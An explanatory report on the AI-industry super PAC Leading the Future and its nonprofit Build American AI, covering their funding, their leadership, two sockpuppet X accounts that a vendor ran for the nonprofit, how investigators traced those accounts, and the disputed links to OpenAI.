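# The sockpuppet meme accounts linked to the AI super PAC Leading the Future

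## What are Leading the Future and Build American AI?

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025 to help elect politicians friendly to their industry. Build American AI is its sister nonprofit. On 3 June 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group The Midas Project, linked both organisations to two anonymous X accounts. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the accounts were "Doomers are dumb", which mocked critics of the AI industry, and "John Doomer", which posed as an extreme critic and posted violent imagery. Within days Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

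In this dispute, "doomer" is slang, usually insulting, for someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A sockpuppet account is one whose operator uses a false identity to make their own views or interests appear to be someone else's.

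A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains, and it must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit that generally doesn't have to name its donors. It can still run "issue ads" that praise or attack a particular candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to submit an annual tax filing with the total it raised, according to NOTUS. A dark money group is an organisation that spends on politics without disclosing where the money came from. Campaign Legal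 Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a group that campaigns for stricter election-finance law, treats super PACs and dark money groups as the two main channels for corporate election spending since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010.

Leading the Future has both.

### How the network fits together

Leading the Future is the central super PAC and passes most of its money to two others, American Mission, which works on Republican races, and Think Big, which works on Democratic ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a project that tracks political money, explains the split as a way to back pro-AI candidates in both parties while opposing those who want stronger oversight. Each received $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million between April and June.

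The network also includes smaller groups. In March 2026 Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. A fourth federal super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres. By 1 December it had spent $2.5 million, all of it on one Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

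Build American AI is the network's persuasion arm and the part that has to disclose the least. In late October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an "offshoot" of the super PAC and reported that it was about to start a multimillion-dollar ad campaign. Its ads would promote the industry's legislative programme, while the super PACs dealt with the 2026 midterm elections.

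### Following $500,000

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which the super PAC filed with the FEC for the period from 15 August to 31 December 2025, lists only four donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, and Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 the same day. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. On 9 October, the super PAC sent $500,000 to the nonprofit Build American AI, care of a post-office box in Seattle, and recorded the purpose as "donation".

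Because all those gifts had already arrived, the origin of that half-million is unusually clear. Individual dollars can't be traced once pooled, but if the sum is divided in proportion to the gifts, about $249,500 came from Andreessen Horowitz, the same amount from the Brockmans, and about $1,000 from Perplexity.

Build American AI doesn't itemise its spending for the FEC as a super PAC does, so the super PAC's filing doesn't show whether the $500,000 donation went on advertising, salaries or the vendor that ran the X accounts. The nonprofit also doesn't have to disclose its other donors, which is probably the larger gap. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to estimate that by early March 2026 Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 just on ads that recruited names for its list of supporters. Those ads alone would have used up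 the traced donation, leaving none of it for the rest of a multimillion-dollar campaign.

Later filings don't account for the difference. Leading the Future's report for January to March 2026 lists no payment to Build American AI (FEC, 2026). The super PAC started the next quarter with a little over $51 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it transferred $20 million that quarter, all to American Mission and Think Big, and had $31.5 million left at the end of June. Those figures leave little room for another large gift to the nonprofit.

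So other people were very likely paying. There is a rough hint of how much. NOTUS put the whole operation's cash on hand at $70 million around the end of 2025, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) counted $49.6 million in the FEC filings of Leading the Future and its affiliates. If both figures are right, some $20 million was in accounts that don't report to the FEC. Build American AI is the obvious candidate, though state committees could have held part of it. Who supplied that money is unknown. (The nonprofit's own director has named OpenAI as a funder, and OpenAI denies it.)

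### The donors, and three different totals

These are the largest donations to the network's federal super PACs that can be matched to a name and a date. The Conway entry comes from Citation Needed and NOTUS, and the rest come from Leading the Future's filings.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz (half each in the names of founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz) | $25 million | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
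| Perplexity | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Think Big |
| Andreessen Horowitz (half each, as before) | $25 million | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future |

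Nearly all of the money came from four donors: the two founders of one venture capital firm, and an OpenAI executive and his wife.

Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, is missing from the table. He was among the backers at the launch, and Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) includes him in a list of donors compiled from "filings and press releases". Yet neither of Leading the Future's reports up to March 2026 itemises a gift from him. He may have promised money and not yet paid it, or he may have given to Build American AI, where no outsider would see it.

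The network's announced totals have run well ahead of its filings. It launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million, which Fortune (2025) described as money the super PAC was "putting" toward AI-friendly politicians. By February 2026 the network had announced more than $125 million, while its main super PAC had reported $50.1 million in contributions for 2025. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the total for Leading the Future and its affiliates at more than $140 million. Some accounts wrongly give $140 million as the launch figure.

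Axios wrote that the groups had "raised" the $140 million. The blog *The Influence Machine* more carefully calls it "total contributions and commitments", which may include pledges that donors haven't yet paid. Citation Needed, using FEC data, counts $80.8 million for the whole election cycle. The remaining $60 million or so could be unpaid pledges, gifts to the nonprofit and to state committees, or some of each. Outsiders can't determine how much belongs in each category.

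### The people in charge and the crypto model

Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist, run Leading the Future. Moffatt founded the Republican digital consultancy Targeted Victory in 2009. The launch press release, reproduced in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), credits the firm with raising over $2 billion online for its clients and serving every major Republican national and state committee. Vlasto, a partner in the communications firm Bamberger & Vlasto, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Nathan Leamer is the executive director of Build American AI, whose vendor ran the accounts.

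Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Targeted Victory as central to the operation, but Leading the Future's itemised expenses up to March 2026 include no payment to Targeted Victory or to Bamberger & Vlasto. In 2025 about $386,000 of the super PAC's $539,000 in running costs went to a Nevada company, Prusik Partners, mostly under headings such as "management consulting" and "legal fees". The super PAC's affiliates may have paid the consultancies themselves, but their accounts are disputed. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that the affiliates American Mission and Think Big were hiding their real payees behind shell companies.

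Vlasto was also the main spokesman for Fairshake, whose methods help explain the design of Leading the Future. The cryptocurrency industry built Fairshake, a super PAC network, to win favorable laws, and Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped create it. Fairshake gave money in both parties and attacked politicians the industry disliked on whatever subject would hurt them most. Obsolete, drawing on a *New Yorker* profile of Lehane, reports that the attacks never mentioned crypto. The method depends on deterrence. A member of Congress who sees a colleague lose a seat to heavy hostile advertising has a reason to keep quiet about the industry, even if the industry spends nothing on that member.

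Leading the Future copied the two-party structure and also picked an early target, Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who was running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, over a fifth of its election money.

One backer, Conway, had previously objected to the approach. According to Sludge (2025), he gave $500,000 to Fairshake but broke with it after a quarrel over Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, in an angry email to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and other crypto investors. Conway also gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Sludge concludes that he "seems to have mended fences" for the sake of AI.

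### What the network wants

Its main policy goal is a single federal AI law that would override ("preempt") state laws. Supporters argue that a company selling the same model nationwide would otherwise have to satisfy a growing number of state rules, some of them contradictory. Moffatt and Vlasto say they want "sensible guardrails", not deregulation, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. In their launch statement, they tied the cause to "economic growth, national security, and global leadership". Vlasto has also denied that the group opposes state laws as such, pointing to its support for New York's RAISE Act. The group supported the version that was enacted after the governor won changes to it, while Bores had pushed for a tougher one.

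Critics describe the same programme differently. Citation Needed describes a single federal framework as mainly a way to cancel stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* summed up the plan at launch as an effort to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the site of a campaign that asks politicians to refuse the network's money, says the goal is to "destroy AI regulation by any means".

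Much of this disagreement is about a federal law that doesn't exist yet. "A national framework" could mean a standard stricter than what most states have now, or one that requires almost nothing. The network's choice of targets is better evidence of what it wants than its slogans, and the $8.2 million spent against Bores makes it less likely that it wants a serious federal law. That isn't conclusive, since someone can think a particular state bill is bad and still want a serious federal one.

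The other side also has wealthy patrons and undisclosed donors. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules, received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, and in the second quarter of 2026 it passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported Bores. Axios still judged that the safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising. Moffatt and Vlasto have portrayed their opponents as the more powerful side. In remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* that Transformer quoted, they described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". The two X accounts targeted the same opponents, one by jeering at them and the other by pretending to be one of them.

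## What did the two accounts post, and about whom?

Lorenz and Johnston described the two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" (whose handle was @JonathanDoomer), in Lorenz's newsletter, User Mag.

### "Doomers are dumb"

The operator of "Doomers are dumb" made their opinion of AI's critics clear in the account's name and hid only who was paying.

Some of the memes used pictures of people with Down syndrome as the punchline, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The joke was on critics of the AI industry, and it worked only if readers took a disability as a sign of stupidity. (The newsletter attributes the memes to the anonymous accounts in general, but they fit "Doomers are dumb" far better than an account that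 was pretending to be a critic.)

The accounts also made personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates who wanted stronger oversight of AI. The Tech Oversight Project doesn't name the targets, but it asks candidates why they would accept support from a group that uses such pictures to mock "your colleagues", which suggests that some of them were politicians. Bores may have been one, given how much the super PAC spent against him, but that is only a guess.

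Johnston (2026) wrote in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the same political operation had gone after him with an anonymous Twitter account and AI-generated tweets. He didn't name the account there. Elsewhere in the article he mentions a different anonymous account, "Doomer Daylight", so he may not have meant "Doomers are dumb".

A political group would have reason to distance itself from this material. Leading the Future wants politicians in both parties to accept its help. If it had posted the Down syndrome memes under its own name, the candidates it supported would have had to answer for them.

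### "John Doomer"

"John Doomer" took more acting than the other account. Obsolete reproduces a passage in which Lorenz and Johnston describe several of its posts. The most serious one answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". Gun owners hang novelty signs with that phrase outside their homes, meaning that they will shoot an intruder instead of calling the American emergency number and waiting for the police. Applied to AI, the phrase implies that people who take the danger seriously should use guns, though the post as Obsolete quotes it doesn't name a target.

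Another post likened Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to a caterpillar that kills other insects and wears their "dismembered body parts" as armour.

In other posts, the character believed that supporters of AI were "assimilated" or "organic drone[s]", which sounds like the Borg, the machine-human villains of *Star Trek*. He also believed that AI would cause an apocalypse in less than 12 months. Some well-informed people hold a milder version of this second belief. Obsolete reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a message saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was describing a possibility over several years. "John Doomer" turned that sort of warning into a near-certainty within months, a prediction that is much easier to laugh at and that events will soon refute.

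The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to the headquarters of technology companies to sabotage the heating and cooling systems of data centres. A company's data centres are usually not at its headquarters, so the lint would not reach them. The joke was presumably that the critic hates the technology and has no idea how it works.

The character also expressed pro-China views and a general hostility to innovation. The pro-China views weren't a simple exaggeration of what critics say, since people can want safety rules for AI companies without sympathizing with the Chinese government. But an opponent who supported China suited Build American AI, which was paying for a separate influencer campaign that presented Chinese AI as a threat to Americans.

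### The attack on Altman

The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman's property, but the timing doesn't show that the two were connected. The attack had probably happened by 24 April 2026, when Model Republic published Johnston's article, which mentions "recent violence against OpenAI". If so, the rifle post went up by about 10 April, and "John Doomer" had been active for at least seven weeks when Lorenz and Johnston exposed the account on 3 June.

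The timing is awkward because, according to Lorenz and Johnston, various figures associated with the super PAC later blamed inflammatory language of the sort "John Doomer" used for the attack on Altman. In April, Johnston had described articles that blamed the violence on the rhetoric of journalists and grassroots organisers. They appeared on Acutus, an AI-written news site that he linked to the network. He added that Lehane, Leamer, Vlasto and Moffatt were making "similar arguments". But he said this after listing several talking points, including criticism of Anthropic and of state AI laws, so it doesn't establish that each of the four men blamed critics for the attack.

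Leamer set out his general position more clearly in an opinion piece for the *Daily Wire*, a conservative news site. He was responding to a different incident, in which someone shot at the door of a councilman named Gibson. Leamer defended data centres, called the shooting an assault on the process of civil debate in public hearings, and criticised those "fostering public panic". He wrote that they had to decide whether they were leading "a revolution or a performance", and that if it was a performance, "it must end".

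Public figures who talk about extinction ought to consider that someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone might conclude that violence is justified. The usual defence is that the warning may be true, in which case people need to hear it, and that most of those who give it want laws, not attacks. That defence doesn't cover "John Doomer", because the person writing the posts wasn't trying to warn anybody, and a frightened or unstable reader had no way of knowing that. By Leamer's own standard, the account was a performance that had to end, and a vendor hired by Leamer's organisation was running it.

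### Satire or false flag?

The two accounts could help each other even if they never interacted. People who want AI regulated mostly produce bills, reports and testimony, which are hard to mock in a meme. "John Doomer" could post about a rifle or an envelope of lint, which are easier to mock. "Doomers are dumb" could then portray everyone who wants AI regulated as a fool. A reader who had seen both accounts might think of the rifle the next time a legislator proposed safety rules for AI companies.

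The word "doomer" makes that association easy because people use it so broadly that it can cover a billionaire philanthropist, a state legislator and an anonymous man with a rifle. An April article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" from Sacks, who had by then left the White House and launched his own AI super PAC. It also discussed wealthy donors to the AI safety movement, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, who were also early investors in Anthropic.

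A July 2026 Politico profile of the super PAC's leaders called the @JonathanDoomer account a "strawman for the arguments LTF felt the other side was making". A strawman is a distorted version of an opponent's position that is easier to attack than the real one. The word seems right, but it doesn't make clear whether readers were supposed to recognize the distortion.

The main argument that the account was satire is that the character was silly. His lint scheme couldn't work, his insults came from science fiction, and few people trying to win others over would choose the surname Doomer. A satirist could also say that "John Doomer" went only a step or two further than a real campaigner. John Sherman, a broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI safety, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Johnston noted this when describing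 an Acutus article that attacked Sherman for it.

Opponents of the super PAC consider the posts a false flag, meaning they were staged so that the people they imitate would be blamed. QuitGPT says the account was meant "to frame activists and call for political violence", and The Tech Oversight Project writes of "false-flag calls for violence". Both groups campaign against the network, and their descriptions are stronger than the posts Obsolete quotes. Of those posts, only the one about the rifle implies violence against people, and it doesn't explicitly call for it.

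Still, the operator's false identity gives them a good argument. If each post had said that Build American AI paid for it, the lint joke would still have worked as a clumsy industry joke about technophobes. But the rifle post would have become a picture of a gun published by a lobbying group, with no critic to blame for it. The pro-China posts would have made no sense, because they were useful only if at least some readers believed that a real opponent of AI had written them.

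Most people on X also see one post at a time. Someone who reads the whole account might work out from the lint and the "organic drones" that it is a joke, but someone who sees only the rifle, perhaps in a screenshot, has far fewer clues. According to Poe's law, an internet adage, people cannot tell a parody of extremism from the real thing without a clear signal of intent.

So the account was probably a caricature whose operator either wanted some readers to take it seriously or didn't much care if they did. That is worse than ordinary satire, but it falls short of the plot to frame activists that QuitGPT describes. Showing such a plot would require evidence of the operator's intent, such as instructions from the client, or an example of someone at the network presenting a "John Doomer" post as a genuine critic's work while knowing where it came from.

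## How were the accounts traced to Build American AI, and what did it admit?

Lorenz and Johnston used circumstantial evidence to link the accounts to Build American AI, and the organisation confirmed the link about a day later. Until then, most of the evidence was also consistent with an unpaid fan of the AI industry running the accounts.

The investigators relied on signs that a company called Memelord was involved, similarities between the posts and Leading the Future's own messages, and who followed and reposted the accounts. This evidence is less direct than an invoice or a login record. The Tech Oversight Project summarised the finding as accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. The investigators could have been right about who ran the accounts but wrong that those people worked for the network.

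### Memelord

Memelord sells meme-making software to marketers, so it would be a natural supplier for a political group that wanted a meme account. Johnston himself called the evidence of Memelord's involvement circumstantial.

If the evidence shows only that someone made a meme with Memelord's software, the account's operator could be any of the company's customers, including a hobbyist. Evidence that a Memelord employee ran an account would be much stronger, although people who work in marketing also post jokes in their own time. In either case, showing that Build American AI was the client would require separate evidence.

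In its admission, as quoted by Transformer, Build American AI mentioned an outside vendor but didn't name it, so the quoted remarks don't confirm that Memelord ran the accounts. Lorenz and Johnston may have been right about the client but wrong about the contractor.

### Matching messages

Transformer reported that Build American AI's recruitment ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". "John Doomer", who was pro-China and hostile to innovation, was almost exactly the kind of opponent that suited this message. He also resembled the critics whom Vlasto and Moffatt had described to the *Wall Street Journal* as wanting to "prevent the American worker from benefiting" from the country's lead in technology, according to Transformer.

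But an unpaid supporter could easily have written the same character, because the idea that critics of AI help China was common by then. In the week of the exposé, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee thought China was fuelling opposition to data centres in the United States and had asked the White House to look into it. The match is better evidence that "John Doomer" wasn't a real critic than of who was paying him. It is even weaker evidence of who was behind "Doomers are dumb", since plenty of people find AI's critics annoying without being paid to say so.

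### Who reposted the accounts

The Tech Oversight Project says almost everyone amplifying the content was affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto and an OpenAI executive. It doesn't specify which account each of them shared. It seems more likely that they shared "Doomers are dumb", since sharing "John Doomer" would have made sense only to mock him.

You'd expect some overlap even if nobody was paying. Vlasto's job is to defeat the people those memes mocked, so he had good reason to enjoy them, and people on the same side of a political fight tend to follow the same accounts.

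The words "almost exclusively" matter because an amusing account run by a real enthusiast should attract some strangers, such as engineers, investors and other anonymous posters. If nearly all of its audience works for one political network, they probably already knew about the account. But The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the super PAC, gives no counts. Coincidence would be hard to believe if affiliates made 450 of an account's 500 reposts, but two or three friends with the same sense of humour could have made five out of six.

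This example uses invented numbers to show how much a clue of this kind can add. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, you think the network secretly pays for one in twenty of the anonymous accounts that mock AI's critics. Each row adds one clue to those above it.

| Clue | Chance of seeing it if the network pays | Chance of seeing it if the operator is an unpaid supporter | Resulting probability that the network pays |
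|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 5% |
| The network's leaders repost the account | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| The posts match the network's messages | 90% | 60% | 24% |
| There are signs of a professional meme company | 50% | 5% | 76% |

The odds that the network is paying the operator start at 1 to 19, or 5%. The reposts are four times as likely if it is paying, so they raise the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. With only that clue, the operator is still probably an unpaid fan. The other two clues alone would bring the probability of payment to 44%, and adding the reposts raises it to 76%. The reposts therefore add 32 percentage points when combined with the other clues, compared with 12 on their own.

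The result depends heavily on the guesses. If hobbyists use the same meme software often enough that a quarter of unpaid accounts would show signs of it, the final figure drops from 76% to 39%. The 76% is also too high because the calculation treats the clues as independent. They are not fully independent, since the network's leaders are more likely to notice a fan who repeats its arguments.

By June, though, a starting probability of one in twenty was probably too low. Johnston had already linked the network to a fake news site, and Lorenz had reported on its undisclosed payments to influencers. Someone who started at one in four because of that record would reach 95% from the same clues. Readers who knew the network's history could therefore reasonably have been convinced on 3 June, though others had good reason to wait for more evidence.

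### The admission

Leading the Future declined to comment before Lorenz and Johnston published. On 4 June, reports emerged that Build American AI had confirmed hiring a vendor for the accounts. The next day, Transformer quoted the group as describing them as "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor". According to the July Politico profile, the group also said the accounts weren't a "core part of their strategy".

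Reports differ slightly on who confessed. Transformer first reported that Leading the Future had been caught operating the accounts and that its "501(c)(4) group" had owned up. That group is Build American AI, which Transformer named in a later article as the source of the admission. Reports that the super PAC itself confessed mistake it for this nonprofit, a legally separate organisation in the same network.

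Build American AI admitted that the vendor was its own. This is stronger evidence than all the earlier clues combined, because the organisation had strong reason to deny the story if it could. Later claims that nobody ever confirmed who was behind the accounts are therefore wrong.

Build American AI disputed what the accounts were, describing the posts as satire. Johnston replied that people who commented on the posts hadn't taken them that way. Comments are an imperfect guide, since angry readers are more likely to reply than those who get the joke, but they do show that some people missed it. Build American AI could still be right that the vendor meant the posts as parody.

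"Parody" is also an odd word for "Doomers are dumb". A parody imitates its target, and that account simply insulted people.

The remark about strategy may concede more than the group intended. Saying that something isn't a core part of a strategy suggests that it is a minor part, and therefore still something the group chose to do. But "core" may not be the group's own word. The "their" suggests that Politico was paraphrasing, since a spokesman would have said "our".

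### What it didn't admit

Build American AI responded differently from Leading the Future. When Johnston caught the network's contractor using the fake news site in April, Leading the Future tweeted that a vendor had used the site "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's engagement, according to Obsolete. In the June remarks that Transformer and Politico reported, Build American AI neither claimed ignorance nor announced that it had dropped the vendor. A few quoted phrases can't prove that it knew what the vendor was posting, but most organisations that didn't know would say so first, as this network had only weeks earlier.

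Who approved the posts is still unknown. A client can agree to "some funny meme accounts" without seeing any posts before they appear, and a vendor that posts every day would find it slow to ask permission each time. The admission leaves open whether Leamer, who runs Build American AI, approved the general idea without knowing about the rifle or read every post.

The organisation chart is not the only reason to ask about Vlasto. Leamer told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto "run LTF which funds my crew BAAI". The super PAC's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, went further and said that those two men alone made all decisions about "candidates, policy or operations". Hunt was denying that OpenAI had any influence, and he presumably didn't mean that they approved every meme. Still, the two leaders can't easily claim sole control of operations to rule out OpenAI's influence and also disclaim responsibility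 for the nonprofit's vendor.

The agency that ran Build American AI's influencer campaign about China told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto. If the meme vendor did too, and Vlasto was reposting its work, he very likely knew who was behind at least one of the accounts. This is an inference from how a different contractor operated, and it doesn't show that he commissioned the accounts or that he saw the rifle post before it went up.

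Build American AI hasn't said what it paid, either, and Leading the Future's filings don't show whether any of its $500,000 gift went to the vendor. The fee may have been small, since running a couple of anonymous accounts costs very little compared with a national advertising campaign.

The number of accounts is uncertain too. Obsolete names two, while Transformer refers to "multiple" accounts and The Tech Oversight Project to a "network". Both may mean the same two accounts, or the vendor may have run others.

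### The investigators and their interests

Lorenz has reported on internet culture and paid influence for years. She was a technology columnist at *The Washington Post* and a reporter at *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic*, according to her biography in her newsletter, User Magazine. She has also covered this kind of marketing outside the AI industry, breaking the story that Michael Bloomberg was running sponsored content on meme accounts during his presidential campaign.

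She did have a personal connection to Build American AI. According to Obsolete, the group's influencer campaign had offered her money to promote its message about Chinese AI, and she wrote about the offer for *Wired* in May. She therefore knew first-hand how the organisation used contractors, and had already exposed it once before the June story.

Johnston has a more obvious stake. The Midas Project scrutinises AI companies, and Johnston says the network had already attacked him through an anonymous account, so he had reason to regard the people he was investigating as opponents. He also writes for Model Republic, which appears to be The Midas Project's publication, since its site links to the group's social media accounts.

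Johnston and Model Republic kept reporting on covert pro-industry campaigns after June. In November, Johnston's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a foreign influence network that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia. Six days later, Philip Dowdell reported in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that one influencer's post, labelled as an ad, had mentioned Build American AI by name. This record shows that Johnston and the outlet have expertise in tracing hidden sponsors, and also that they consistently choose targets on the industry's side.

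It is less clear who funds The Midas Project, even though the dispute is about undisclosed money. If its donors also paid for campaigns against Leading the Future, readers would have reason to check its conclusions more carefully. Build American AI has confirmed the central finding, so the investigators' interests matter mostly for the claims it didn't confirm, above all the suggestion that Memelord was the vendor.

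## Is OpenAI connected to the super PAC?

OpenAI says it doesn't fund or direct Leading the Future. It acknowledges that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the super PAC money, and that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on its creation. OpenAI set out its position in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) on 1 June, two days before Lorenz and Johnston exposed the accounts. The company said it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had dealt with Leading the Future "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company". It added that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represents its views.

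In May, an OpenAI spokesperson had made a broader denial to Lorenz, who was writing about the influencer campaign for *Wired*. The spokesperson said OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them", according to Obsolete. The June statement's sentence about donations doesn't cover Build American AI, the nonprofit whose vendor ran the accounts, because the group is neither a super PAC nor a campaign.

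Critics often conflate four claims: that OpenAI funded the super PAC, that its executives did, that it helped create the super PAC, and that it knew about the X accounts or ordered them. In its newsletter about the exposé, The Tech Oversight Project calls Leading the Future "funded by OpenAI and Palantir" and then, a few lines later, "funded by executives from OpenAI and Palantir". Public filings show that an OpenAI executive gave money to the super PAC, but the evidence that the company did comes mostly from one man's text messages.

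### Did the company itself pay?

On 3 May, Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, texted Transformer that "four separate entities" funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

OpenAI and the super PAC contradicted him. Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesman, said no part of the network had ever received funding from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" Build American AI.

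Leamer ought to know who funds his organisation, and he had no obvious reason to invent a donor. But he may have been speaking loosely. The Brockmans had given Leading the Future $25 million, Leading the Future funds Build American AI, and someone in Leamer's job could easily call that OpenAI's money in a text message. The phrase "corporate funders" doesn't fit a married couple well, but the rest of his explanation fits this reading well, since he described donors dealing with the super PAC and the super PAC paying him.

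The super PAC's 2025 filing names four donors, and OpenAI isn't one of them. Leamer also counted four, but the filing has four only because it lists Greg and Anna Brockman separately. Build American AI, the nonprofit, doesn't have to publish its donors, so in its case there is only Leamer's claim and two flat denials of it.

The denials are probably true. They are specific, and a single payment record would disprove them. OpenAI's staff have also leaked internal messages about the super PAC to reporters, and anyone who knew of a company payment would have had a good reason to leak that too.

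The Brockmans may never have given directly to Build American AI, but the super PAC sent the nonprofit $500,000 from a pool of money, half of which the Brockmans had contributed.

### Was Brockman's donation personal?

The couple gave their own money, and the filings list it under their names. But Brockman told *Wired* in February 2026 that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, which he described as developing highly capable AI and distributing its benefits to all of humanity. Those donations also included $25 million to President Trump's super PAC, according to Obsolete.

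People can hold that view and still be acting privately. A nurse who donates to a campaign for better-funded hospitals is helping her employer, but that doesn't make it the hospital's donation. A company's president is different because he helps decide what the company wants from the government and politicians know where he works.

Theodore Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, wrote in a post that Obsolete quotes that the point of a donation in a "personal capacity" is that "you can have it both ways". A company can disown the gift when it becomes embarrassing and claim it when that is convenient. OpenAI has mostly disowned this donation in public, but it wouldn't need to claim it if politicians made the connection themselves.

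Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that people in his field routinely hear congressional offices say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's top executives fund it. This is one person's account from an argument on X, but Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, inadvertently supported it. According to Transformer, Jain welcomed the June statement as something that employees could "show congressional staff". Employees would have little need to do that if the staff already thought of the two organisations as separate.

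Because of what congressional staff believe, a legislator could take the super PAC's spending as a threat from OpenAI, even if nobody at the company intended one. Those beliefs aren't evidence that OpenAI controls the super PAC.

Some OpenAI employees reject the link. Roon, a pseudonymous employee with a large following on X, called it "definitely a mistake" to treat Leading the Future as equivalent to OpenAI's global affairs team, and said the two had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, who has since left, was more tentative. In an exchange about Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the super PAC spent millions to defeat, he wrote that he wasn't aware of any relationship that OpenAI had with Bores "as a company", but that he didn't expect to persuade his critic that the distinction meant anything. These employees know what their colleagues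 think of the super PAC but may not know what Brockman or Lehane has discussed with it in private.

Obsolete, which is very critical of OpenAI, argues that the company's denials are mainly for its own staff. It says AI researchers are scarce and can easily leave, so OpenAI's leaders need them not to feel responsible for the super PAC's tactics. The timing supports part of this argument. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. The statement followed shortly afterwards. But OpenAI would also want to reassure its staff if it had nothing to do with the super PAC.

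Leading the Future announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the *Times* that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but the money didn't come then or in the following quarter. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes a Slack message that Brockman sent to staff in June and that the *Times* later obtained. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

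Brockman sent that message ten days after OpenAI's statement, so about a week after Build American AI admitted its link to the X accounts. The lines that Stan quotes don't mention the accounts. The couple had also missed the March deadline two months before anyone exposed them, so the accounts can't explain the original delay. They may have helped turn a late donation into a cancelled one. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, gives the credit to pressure from staff. (Garrison Lovely also writes Obsolete.)

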